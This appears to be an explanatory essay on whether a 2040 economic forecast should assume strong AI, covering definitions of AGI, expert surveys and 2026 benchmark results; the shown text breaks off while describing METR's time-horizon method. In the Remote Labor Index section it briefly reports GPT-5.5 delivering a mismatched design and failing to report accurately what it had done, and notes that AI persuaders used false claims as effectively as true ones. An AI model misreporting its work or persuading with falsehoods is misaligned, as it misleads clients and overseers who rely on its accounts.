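# Should a Forecast for 2040 Assume Strong AI?

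## What the assumption says and what a baseline is

For forecasters, strong AI means general-purpose artificial intelligence that reasons, plans, learns and communicates well enough to do most human cognitive work. Most people in the field call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term they define in many ways. Researchers disagree by decades about when such a system will exist. Someone forecasting 2040 cannot wait for them to agree, because the answer affects almost every other number in the forecast, from employment and wages to electricity demand.

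Consider a planner at an electricity utility who must estimate her region's demand in 2040. Power stations and transmission lines take many years to approve and build, so she needs a figure now. Her model has lines for population, heating, vehicles and industry. If strong AI arrives in the early 2030s, data centres could add a great deal to the total, some offices might close, and factories might open that nobody has yet proposed. She could decide that all this is too speculative and leave AI out. The model will still produce a figure for 2040, though, and it will be a figure for a world without strong AI. Write *D* for demand, *A* for the arrival of strong AI by 2040 and *p* for its probability. Her expected demand is then

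$E[D] = p \, E[D \mid A] + (1-p) \, E[D \mid \text{not } A]$

and leaving out the first term amounts to setting *p* to zero. Zero may be close enough, if *p* is small or if the two conditional figures hardly differ. But it is a position on AI like any other, and she needs a reason for it. A labour ministry that has to decide how many nurses, accountants and lorry drivers to train is in the same spot, since people who start training in 2030 will spend most of their careers after 2040.

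### Baselines, scenarios and forecasts

The planner's main figure is her baseline, the course of events against which a forecast compares other cases. A baseline need not be what the forecaster expects. The US Congressional Budget Office, for example, assumes in its budget baseline that current tax and spending laws will stay broadly the same. Everyone involved knows that Congress will change them, but the baseline lets them measure the effect of those changes. So a planner may leave strong AI out of her baseline even if she thinks it quite likely, provided she tells her readers so. Otherwise, they will probably assume the baseline is what she expects.

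A scenario describes one possible future, which need not be the most likely one. For example, a developer might sell strong AI from 2033, and by 2040 the region's data centres might use as much power as its households. Even at a probability of 5%, this scenario might deserve substantial planning if the present grid could not meet that demand.

A conditional forecast states what will happen if a condition holds, without estimating how likely the condition is. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities collected such forecasts from 69 economists, as well as from AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of consistently accurate forecasts). According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, the economists expected US labour force participation to fall from about 61.9%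 to 59.3% by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Rapid progress meant AI that completes years of research in days and acts as independently as a chief executive. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the experts thought economic growth could also reach rates unseen since the Second World War in the fastest cases. The economists gave the rapid case a probability of 14%.

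That 14% is a prediction: a claim about what will happen, in this instance with a probability attached. The 59.3% is not one. Anybody who writes that economists expect participation to drop below 60% by 2030 has lost the condition on the way, and has turned a case to which they gave one chance in seven into the thing they expect. (Without any condition, the median economist expected a fall of 1.6 percent over five years.)

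Predictions about AI are usually dates, and "the forecast" can mean either of two. The median year is the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. The modal year is the year in which it is most likely to happen. When a forecaster's probabilities have a long tail into the distant future, the modal year tends to be earlier than the median, sometimes much earlier. A forecaster can therefore think that 2032 is the most likely year for strong AI to arrive, and also that it probably won't have arrived by the end of that year. Many forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened, and then adjust it for evidence about the specific case.

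A recommendation depends on consequences as well as probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research institute RAND, recommends that government agencies prepare responses to an early arrival of AGI. It compares this to a crisis over Taiwan, for which defence planners prepare thoroughly even if they think it unlikely. An agency can follow this advice while believing that strong AI will not exist in 2040, so it would be a mistake to cite the advice as evidence that it will.

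### What would count as planning or learning

A forecaster who assumes "general-purpose AI that reasons, plans, learns and communicates" by the end of 2040 has to specify how much of each ability she means. Otherwise the assumption will be hard to check, because software met a weak sense of most of these words long ago. A satellite navigator plans routes, a spam filter learns, and a telephone menu communicates in a limited way.

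For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked about 39 tasks and described most of them concretely enough that it would be clear if a system failed.

"General-purpose" means that one system handles the whole range of cognitive tasks, including kinds its developer did not prepare it for. Sarma and colleagues describe a test that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. It adapts human tests to AI for each of the ten domains in a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. The profile of scores matters more than the average, because a system that drafts contracts better than any lawyer but cannot remember what the client told it last week is not general in the sense that a labour forecast needs.

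Reasoning, the least contentious of the verbs, means reaching correct conclusions in cases unlike those in the training data. One task in the survey was to choose and prove theorems that leading mathematics journals would publish.

To plan, a system must take a goal, work out the steps, carry them out, notice when a step has failed and change course. Grace and colleagues give the example of a system that receives a one-sentence research question in machine learning and, with no more help from people, must run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Task length is a natural measure of this ability. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons, defines AGI as AI that automates the great majority of non-physical work at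 an expert level, including projects that take several months.

"Learns" is the word most likely to cause an argument in 2040. Every modern AI model learns during training, when its developer adjusts it using large amounts of data. A model can also pick up a rule from examples during a conversation, but it loses the rule when the conversation ends. A new employee learns on the job and is better at it in her sixth month than in her first week. In AI, continual learning means this kind of lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new training run by the developer. A forecaster who means continual learning should say so explicitly, because a system could do well on everything else and lack it.

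Another question is how much experience a system needs. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. As a rough comparison, they said that DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. An AI that needs two thousand times as much practice as a person will do well where practice is easy to simulate, but badly where each attempt takes a week and involves a real customer.

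Communicating takes more than fluent prose. One survey task was to provide telephone banking as well as human operators do, including handling unusual requests, without annoying customers more than humans do. In professional work, the system must also ask when the brief is unclear and report accurately what it did and failed to do. Accurate reporting may be the harder of these two requirements. Only 20% of the researchers who answered a question about this in 2023 thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

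None of this requires consciousness. The philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* introduced the phrase "strong AI" for a different claim, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. Searle argued against that claim by imagining a man in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. A forecaster can accept Searle's argument, because a program that does accounts correctly and cheaply reduces the demand for accountants whether or not it understands what it is doing.

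### Four readings of the assumption

In its weakest form, the assumption is that an AI will be able to converse and reason on any subject by 2040. This is close to the lowest of the five levels in Google DeepMind's framework. At that level, "Emerging" AGI matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, while at the highest, "Superhuman" AGI outperforms every skilled person. METR notes that ChatGPT and Gemini already count as "Emerging", so a planner who assumes only this much for 2040 is assuming roughly what already exists.

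A stronger reading is an AI that does most remote professional work, meaning paid work a person could do from home with a computer. METR's definition of AGI fits this reading well, and so does "most human cognitive work" in the definition of strong AI. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, comes close with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But the charter does not exclude physical work and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, does not specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. Half of all tasks, for example, is quite a different threshold from half of all hours or half of all wages.

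High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a much more demanding standard. Grace and colleagues told their respondents that it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery. The definition excludes only aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. Because the machines must also be cheaper, one that did every task better than human workers but cost ten times their wage would not qualify.

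Forecasters have also used the initials HLMI for easier targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which HLMI stood for *human*-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition is easier to check because it has a number and a fixed comparison group. A thousand specialised programs could meet it together without any general system among them, though for labour demand the difference may hardly matter. Müller and Bostrom, in a survey published in 2016, used HLMI to mean a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Sarma and colleagues, whose report was drafted mostly by language models under human direction, quote Müller and Bostrom's wording beside results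 from the 2023 survey, although the 2023 respondents had answered a question about every task.

Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. By definition, it is hardly stronger than HLMI, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task could probably do every occupation. It belongs at the top of the scale because of when researchers said they expected it to happen.

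Superintelligence goes beyond all of these and means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A forecast can assume strong AI in 2040 without assuming superintelligence.

Some definitions don't refer to capability. METR lists two based on economic results, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. These are easy to check, but useless to a forecaster who wants to know how AI will affect growth, because the assumption would already contain the answer. Sarma and colleagues mention the opposite approach, which sets a threshold for training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). Regulators like this approach because compute is comparatively easy to observe, but compute does not determine what the model can do.

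### From the laboratory to the economy

Whichever reading a forecaster picks, she also has to say which stage the system must have reached. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when that capability is part of widely used products or workflows. The onset of societal transformation comes when the effects become measurable at scale, in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right because they are predicting different stages.

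The time between the stages depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after its invention. Productivity gains from electricity across US manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. At that pace, an AI that firms began to adopt in 2035 would show up in the productivity figures between 2055 and 2075, and a labour ministry could largely ignore it in a forecast for 2040. Sarma and colleagues counter that software spreads quickly and doesn't require rewiring a factory, and they point to the 100 million users that ChatGPT gained within two months of its launch. They add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. ChatGPT's growth shows that the first step can be very short, but the comparison is a little unfair to electricity, because people trying a chatbot is an early sign of deployment and a rise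 in the productivity of a whole sector is the last stage.

Different planners need to track different stages of AI development and use. Developers draw power to train a model before they have sold anything, so an electricity planner has to track development itself. A labour ministry can wait for signs that employers are changing whom they hire.

People who disagree about AI in 2040 could be disagreeing about any of the stages. To find out which, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI developer that published the study. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, against 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their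 own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of that link was very similar. This suggests that the two groups disagree a good deal about capability and much less about its effect on jobs. Employees of an AI developer are an unusual comparison group, because they see more of the technology than other people do and have more at stake in it.

### How the wording moves the date

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The two milestones ought to arrive at nearly the same time, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the forecasts are 69 years apart. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts' own summary of the survey, explains that some respondents were asked about HLMI and others about full automation, so individual researchers were not contradicting themselves.

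Other rounds of the survey also show a gap between the median dates for HLMI and full automation. It was 77 years in the 2016 survey, first reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and 104 years in 2022. In December 2024 it was still 56 years, with medians of 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap is much smaller at the early end of the distribution. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

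Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the 69-year gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who fear a war or a collapse may have given later dates for full automation. But they would have to consider such disruption very likely for this to explain so large a gap. The assumption also makes 2047 a conditional forecast, though hardly anyone quotes it as one.

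The order of the questions may have had a larger effect. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when lorry drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Answering those questions could easily have made them think of obstacles. The word "occupation" may also have brought physical work to mind in a way that "task" did not. The answers about the last occupations are some evidence against this, because respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in the sciences.

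The remaining suggestion, which matters most for a planner, is that some respondents may have thought about adoption when asked about whole occupations, even though both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". In that case, the 2116 date partly reflects the time needed for adoption, which would explain part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues, in a reviewed RAND report, describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the instruction excluded, so respondents could have misread the question the same way.

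Both dates are for milestones that include all physical work. Strong AI, meaning a system that does most remote professional work, would presumably come earlier, but the two questions cannot show how much earlier.

The dates also change with the way the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asked the other half how likely it would be in 10, 20 and 40 years. The first half's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years ahead, and the second half's put it at 34. Sarma and colleagues say this framing effect is ten to 15 years, but the difference in the survey's own figures for this question is 17.

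The two answers, counted from 2023, are 2040 and 2057. The headline figure of 2047 weights both groups equally because Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate. This is a particular problem for a 2040 forecast, because whether AI researchers gave HLMI an even chance by that year depended on which of two logically equivalent questions they received.

### A version that can turn out false

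A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by writing the assumption so that a stranger could check it in January 2041. She has to fix a capability, a standard of reliability, a cost, a degree of availability and a date. For strong AI the result might look like this:

> By 31 December 2040, at least one general-purpose AI system on open sale can do at least 90% of the work, measured in hours, that people did for pay entirely by computer in 2025, including projects that take a skilled person three months. It needs no human help beyond the brief a new employee would get and answers to its questions. Over repeated attempts, it succeeds at least as often as the median professional who did that work in 2025, and makes serious errors no more often. It gets better at a job over six months without a new training run by its developer. Its full cost, including any checking the buyer has to do, is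 below what that professional cost to employ.

The 90% figure and the fixed comparison group follow Zhang and colleagues' survey. Without a fixed year, the bar would rise as professionals got better with the help of AI, and the assumption might never come true however capable the systems became. The sentence on repeated attempts is included because an AI that completed half of its three-month projects would be a remarkable achievement but of little use to an employer who could not tell which half. "On open sale" rules out a prototype that only its developer can use but leaves open how many firms buy the system. The labour ministry therefore needs a second assumption, with its own date, about the share of employers who use it. The electricity planner may prefer to replace "on open sale" with "in existence".

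The numbers are somewhat arbitrary. Someone could defend 80% or 95%, or a project of one month instead of three. Each choice would change the probability, so it is important to choose before estimating it. The sentence about improvement on the job could by itself make the whole statement false in 2040, if developers by then sell a system that does everything else on the list but learns only when they retrain it. A forecaster who thinks such a system ought to count should remove that sentence now.

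## How much of the assumed system exists in 2026

A forecaster who has written down her assumption about strong AI can check it against the AI systems that exist now. She then has to estimate only the probability that AI will gain the missing capabilities by 2040, so it helps to know how much is missing.

Most of the results below are for Anthropic's Claude models, which include Opus and the more expensive Fable, and OpenAI's GPT models. Many of the tests use agents, which are models that have tools such as a browser and work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Scores have risen so fast that a result from spring 2026 can be a poor guide to performance that autumn.

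### Communication

Persuasion is a demanding test of communication, because the listener decides whether it has worked. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

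The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Later, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

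The researchers also tested persuasion with real money. Each participant had a £1 bonus, and either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade them to give some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

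These conversations were all in writing, which suits a language model. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved. True claims worked about as well as false ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

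A firm that uses AI for written sales conversations has no reason to slow it down, so the full-speed result is the relevant one for a forecast. But professional communication also requires asking questions about a brief and reporting on work, which the persuasion experiments don't test. AI systems have problems with both in tests of longer work.

### Generality

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains the most systematic test of breadth. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test covers ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

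| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The score for on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving problems that can't be solved from habit or memory alone, rose from zero to seven points in about two years. The score for retrieval, which includes not making things up, did not improve. Both models scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory.

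Because every ability has the same weight, a system that stored no new memories but was perfect at everything else would still score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict automation, because it measures basic abilities and leaves out specialised knowledge. OpenAI and its competitors have released several stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so GPT-5's score of 57 is better read as a minimum for the best systems of late 2026 than as an estimate of their scores.

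### Planning and finishing the job

A system that can plan must list its steps, carry them out, and notice when one has failed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, consists of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, an expenses claim, the agent must follow a tutorial, operate an old reimbursement website, find the right amount among messy receipts, find an employee's details in an earlier report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

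In the first OSWorld, a typical task took a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of it but completed only 20.6% of the longer tasks, the best result in the paper. The higher score alone could make AI seem better at using a computer than it is.

It also earned 54.8% in partial credit, which is easy to confuse with its full-completion rate. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete $0.95^{27}$ of its tasks, or about a quarter. (Real checkpoints are not independent, since one early mistake can spoil many later ones.) A labour forecast needs the full-completion rate, because an accounts department will return an expenses claim with the wrong amount on it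 however well the agent did the rest.

The agents had little trouble with clicking or coding, but they lost track of constraints the user had stated, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

Scores have risen since, although it is hard to say by how much. In a table reproduced by the software company Vellum, Anthropic reports full completion of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, 39.6% for Opus 5 and 36.1% for Fable 5, all on a revised set of tasks from August 2026. Steel.dev, whose leaderboard collects published results, cautions that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for the Fable 5.1 run. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran Opus 5 itself and got 31.4%, eight points below Anthropic's figure. Meta reports 32.0% for its Muse Spark 1.3. The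 best agents of autumn 2026 finish about three to four tasks in ten, up from two in ten for the best agent in the original paper.

### Paid freelance work

The expenses claim is a realistic task, but the Remote Labor Index uses jobs that somebody paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied projects, and the developers kept 240 of them, worth about $144,000 in total. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they decide a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

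When *Remote Labor Index* came out in October 2025, the best agent scored less than 3%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder put Fable 5 at 16.1%.) The top score rose sixfold in less than a year, partly because the set-up changed. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their drafts. Their budgets were also larger, at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests.

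Those budgets allow a rough check on cost, which is part of the stronger versions of the assumption. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every attempt and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable result would cost about $950. Actual spending was lower, because the testers set the limit so that not too many projects would reach it. But the estimate also leaves out the buyer's work of finding the roughly one in six results that are usable. The professionals charged $633 on average, and half of the projects cost $200 or less.

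She cannot easily leave the checking to another AI. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge that had matched human verdicts on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to catch this. GPT-5.5 also clearly failed to report accurately what it had done.

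Success on these projects did not fall as the human working time rose, which complicates the use of task length as a measure of difficulty, as in METR's time horizons. Current models finish in minutes some work that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI within particular fields, such as coding, but not across remote work as a whole.

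15.8% is only a rough guide to the share of remote work that AI can do, and it could be too high or too low. The index leans towards design, video and 3D modelling, which most people with office jobs never do. It also excludes work that involves talking to the client or waiting months for the outcome, which is where an AI that guesses and forgets would probably do worst. In most professions, somebody also has to work out what the project is before starting it. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end.

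### Open-ended research

Research is a good place to look for that ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing the machine-learning paper milestone in Grace and colleagues' survey. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables have shifted from the data a model was trained on.

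An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each of two papers, along with six days, web access, graphics processors for experiments and $3,000 to spend on model use. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including surveying the literature, running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashing machines and typesetting the results. The researchers had to step in for only one software bug. This surprised people who knew the field well. Of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

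The agents failed at deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both started with ambitious ideas, dropped them after small, weak experiments, and wrote up a negative result instead. Neither changed course fundamentally after the first ten hours, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer read their drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

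The agents had mixed results on accurate reporting. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. But one reviewer found the writing so "dense and heavily hedged" that he often could not tell what the agent had done. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

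Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had much the same result. There is also some contrary evidence. In 2025, a paper by Sakana's AI Scientist passed review for a conference workshop, and one by Intology's Zochi, with some human help on the manuscript, was accepted to the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference. Kirgis and colleagues give these little weight, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and because reviewing is partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The objection is fair, but a reviewer who has spent months on her own answer to a question isn't a neutral judge of someone else's answer.

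AI developers say that their models already do a growing part of their research. This could be true even though two papers were rejected, if the models' work is mostly engineering.

### Four ways to learn

"Learns" is the part of the assumption with the largest gap between what AI systems do and what the word suggests. For example, an AI bookkeeper might have a client who always pays one supplier in two instalments. The system could come to handle this correctly in four ways.

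The developer could have trained the model on records that contain the pattern. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and normally ends before the customer first uses the model. The model will have learned a lot about bookkeeping in general, but no developer will have trained it on this client's habits.

The client could mention the instalments in conversation. They would then be in the model's context window, the text it can process at one time, but its weights would not change.

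To keep the information for the next conversation, the product could save a note, such as "this supplier: two instalments", and put it back into the context window. Notes work well for facts that fit on one line, but less well for skills that a bookkeeper picks up over a year and can't explain, such as a sense of which invoices look wrong. The system also has to record the right things, find them again and act on them. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments could keep a running research log, but within six days they were ignoring explicit instructions about how to divide their time.

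With continual learning, the system's weights or some other lasting part of it would change as it worked, so that it improved even at things nobody had written down. Leaving training switched on is not enough, because a network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They can limit this by mixing old examples in with the new ones, or by leaving the main model unchanged and training a small add-on. Another difficulty is that one set of weights may serve millions of customers. If the developer updates it with one client's accounts, details could leak to another client, and a separate version for each client costs more.

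GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' table is the most direct evidence on this point. The tests include recalling a story after a delay and applying a user's corrections consistently over time without a reminder. The score is weak evidence about newer products that keep better notes. No test described here lasts long enough to show improvement over six months on the job, so a forecaster whose assumption includes that requirement should treat it as unmet.

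### Learning something new quickly

Speed of learning is a separate matter, and one test of it changed substantially in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes from the earlier, static versions that developers' training data can come to target even a carefully built set of puzzles. The new version therefore puts the system into an unfamiliar interactive environment, where it has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how efficiently the system acts compared with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier technical report, equates this efficiency with learning efficiency, since someone who understands a new game quickly wastes fewer moves.

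People can solve all of the environments in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%, according to an April revision of the foundation's paper. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores came from the same model running in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information the model receives at each step, which tools it has and how much of its earlier experience stays in the context window. The foundation got the lower score with its Standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike, and the higher score with a harness that had context-management features designed by OpenAI. The record of past moves keeps growing in a long game, and a system that keeps the useful parts in context will waste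 fewer actions.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one for comparing models. Someone forecasting employment might reasonably prefer 99.9%, because employers buy a whole product and don't care which part of it handles memory. The gap between the two scores suggests that better handling of context can make up for much of what a model lacks. Neither score shows that the system would retain what it learned for its next job.

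### Physical work

Only the two strongest readings, HLMI and full automation of labour, depend on robots. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that robots still struggle in environments that haven't been set up for them. The main exception is autonomous vehicles, which have reached large-scale use and have promising early safety records.

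Driving may be unusually easy to automate because roads have markings, signs and common rules, whereas a plumber works in a different bathroom each day. Neither the Remote Labor Index nor Hendrycks and colleagues' score includes physical work, so progress on either isn't evidence that machines will meet the physical requirements of HLMI by 2040.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran an article titled *AGI has arrived*. There is a serious case for this claim. One system can now write, program, do mathematics and argue about almost any subject, and it beats world champions in written debate. No human is good at everything, so it seems unfair to demand that of a machine. We also don't usually say that a person who can no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury has lost her general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3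 to identify what was still missing on the way to AGI, and six months after its release, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" it.

The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, disputes that it is, according to the Expansión article. The best argument on this side is that general intelligence means a complete set of abilities, and that strength in some cannot make up for the absence of others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this argument to the strong claim that AGI exists. Those who make that claim compare AI with a well-educated adult, but the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues scored in 2025 fail that comparison because their abilities are too uneven.

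*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the critics, Hendrycks and colleagues, do not say whether a system meets their definition if it performs well only when prompted. If so, a system could score 100 and still need a person to set it every task. The critics' numbers are also out of date, because nobody can infer Astra's score from GPT-5's.

Those who say AGI has arrived are probably right if the standard is intelligence, but wrong if it is fitness for employment, because of the systems' limited memory. A woman who forgot each working day by the next morning might be brilliant, but few firms would let her run their accounts. A forecast of jobs, wages or electricity should use the employer's standard, and by that standard strong AI had not arrived by the autumn of 2026. Whether language models could ever meet it is a separate dispute.

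The table sets the four readings of the assumption against this evidence, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Reading | What exists in 2026 | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that converses and reasons on any subject | More persuasive in writing than elite debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues); GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Reliable accuracy, which this reading does not require | Met |
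| AI that does most remote professional work | 15.8% of freelance projects (Center for AI Safety); roughly 30–40% of long computer tasks; all the engineering in two research projects (Kirgis and colleagues) | Judgement on open-ended work, checking its own results, lasting improvement on the job | Partly met |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Parts of the remote work above; driving | Most remote work at professional quality, most physical work in unstructured places, lower cost across all tasks | Not met |
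| Full automation of labour: every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | The same parts | Everything missing for HLMI, combined into whole occupations | Not met |

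## Projecting measured trends to 2040

AI systems in 2026 do part of what strong AI requires, and they improve every few months. One way to estimate when they will do the rest is to measure that improvement and extrapolate. Most forecasters who try this use METR's time horizons. If the horizons kept growing at any recent rate, AI systems would be able to complete year-long tasks well before 2040. That is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to judge whether METR's tasks resemble paid work and whether the growth rate can last.

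### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and software can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded.

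An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its results. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, the curve gives the probability of success as

$P(t) = \dfrac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$

where METR estimates *h* and *b* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, *b*, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the model succeeds four times in five, and it is always shorter.

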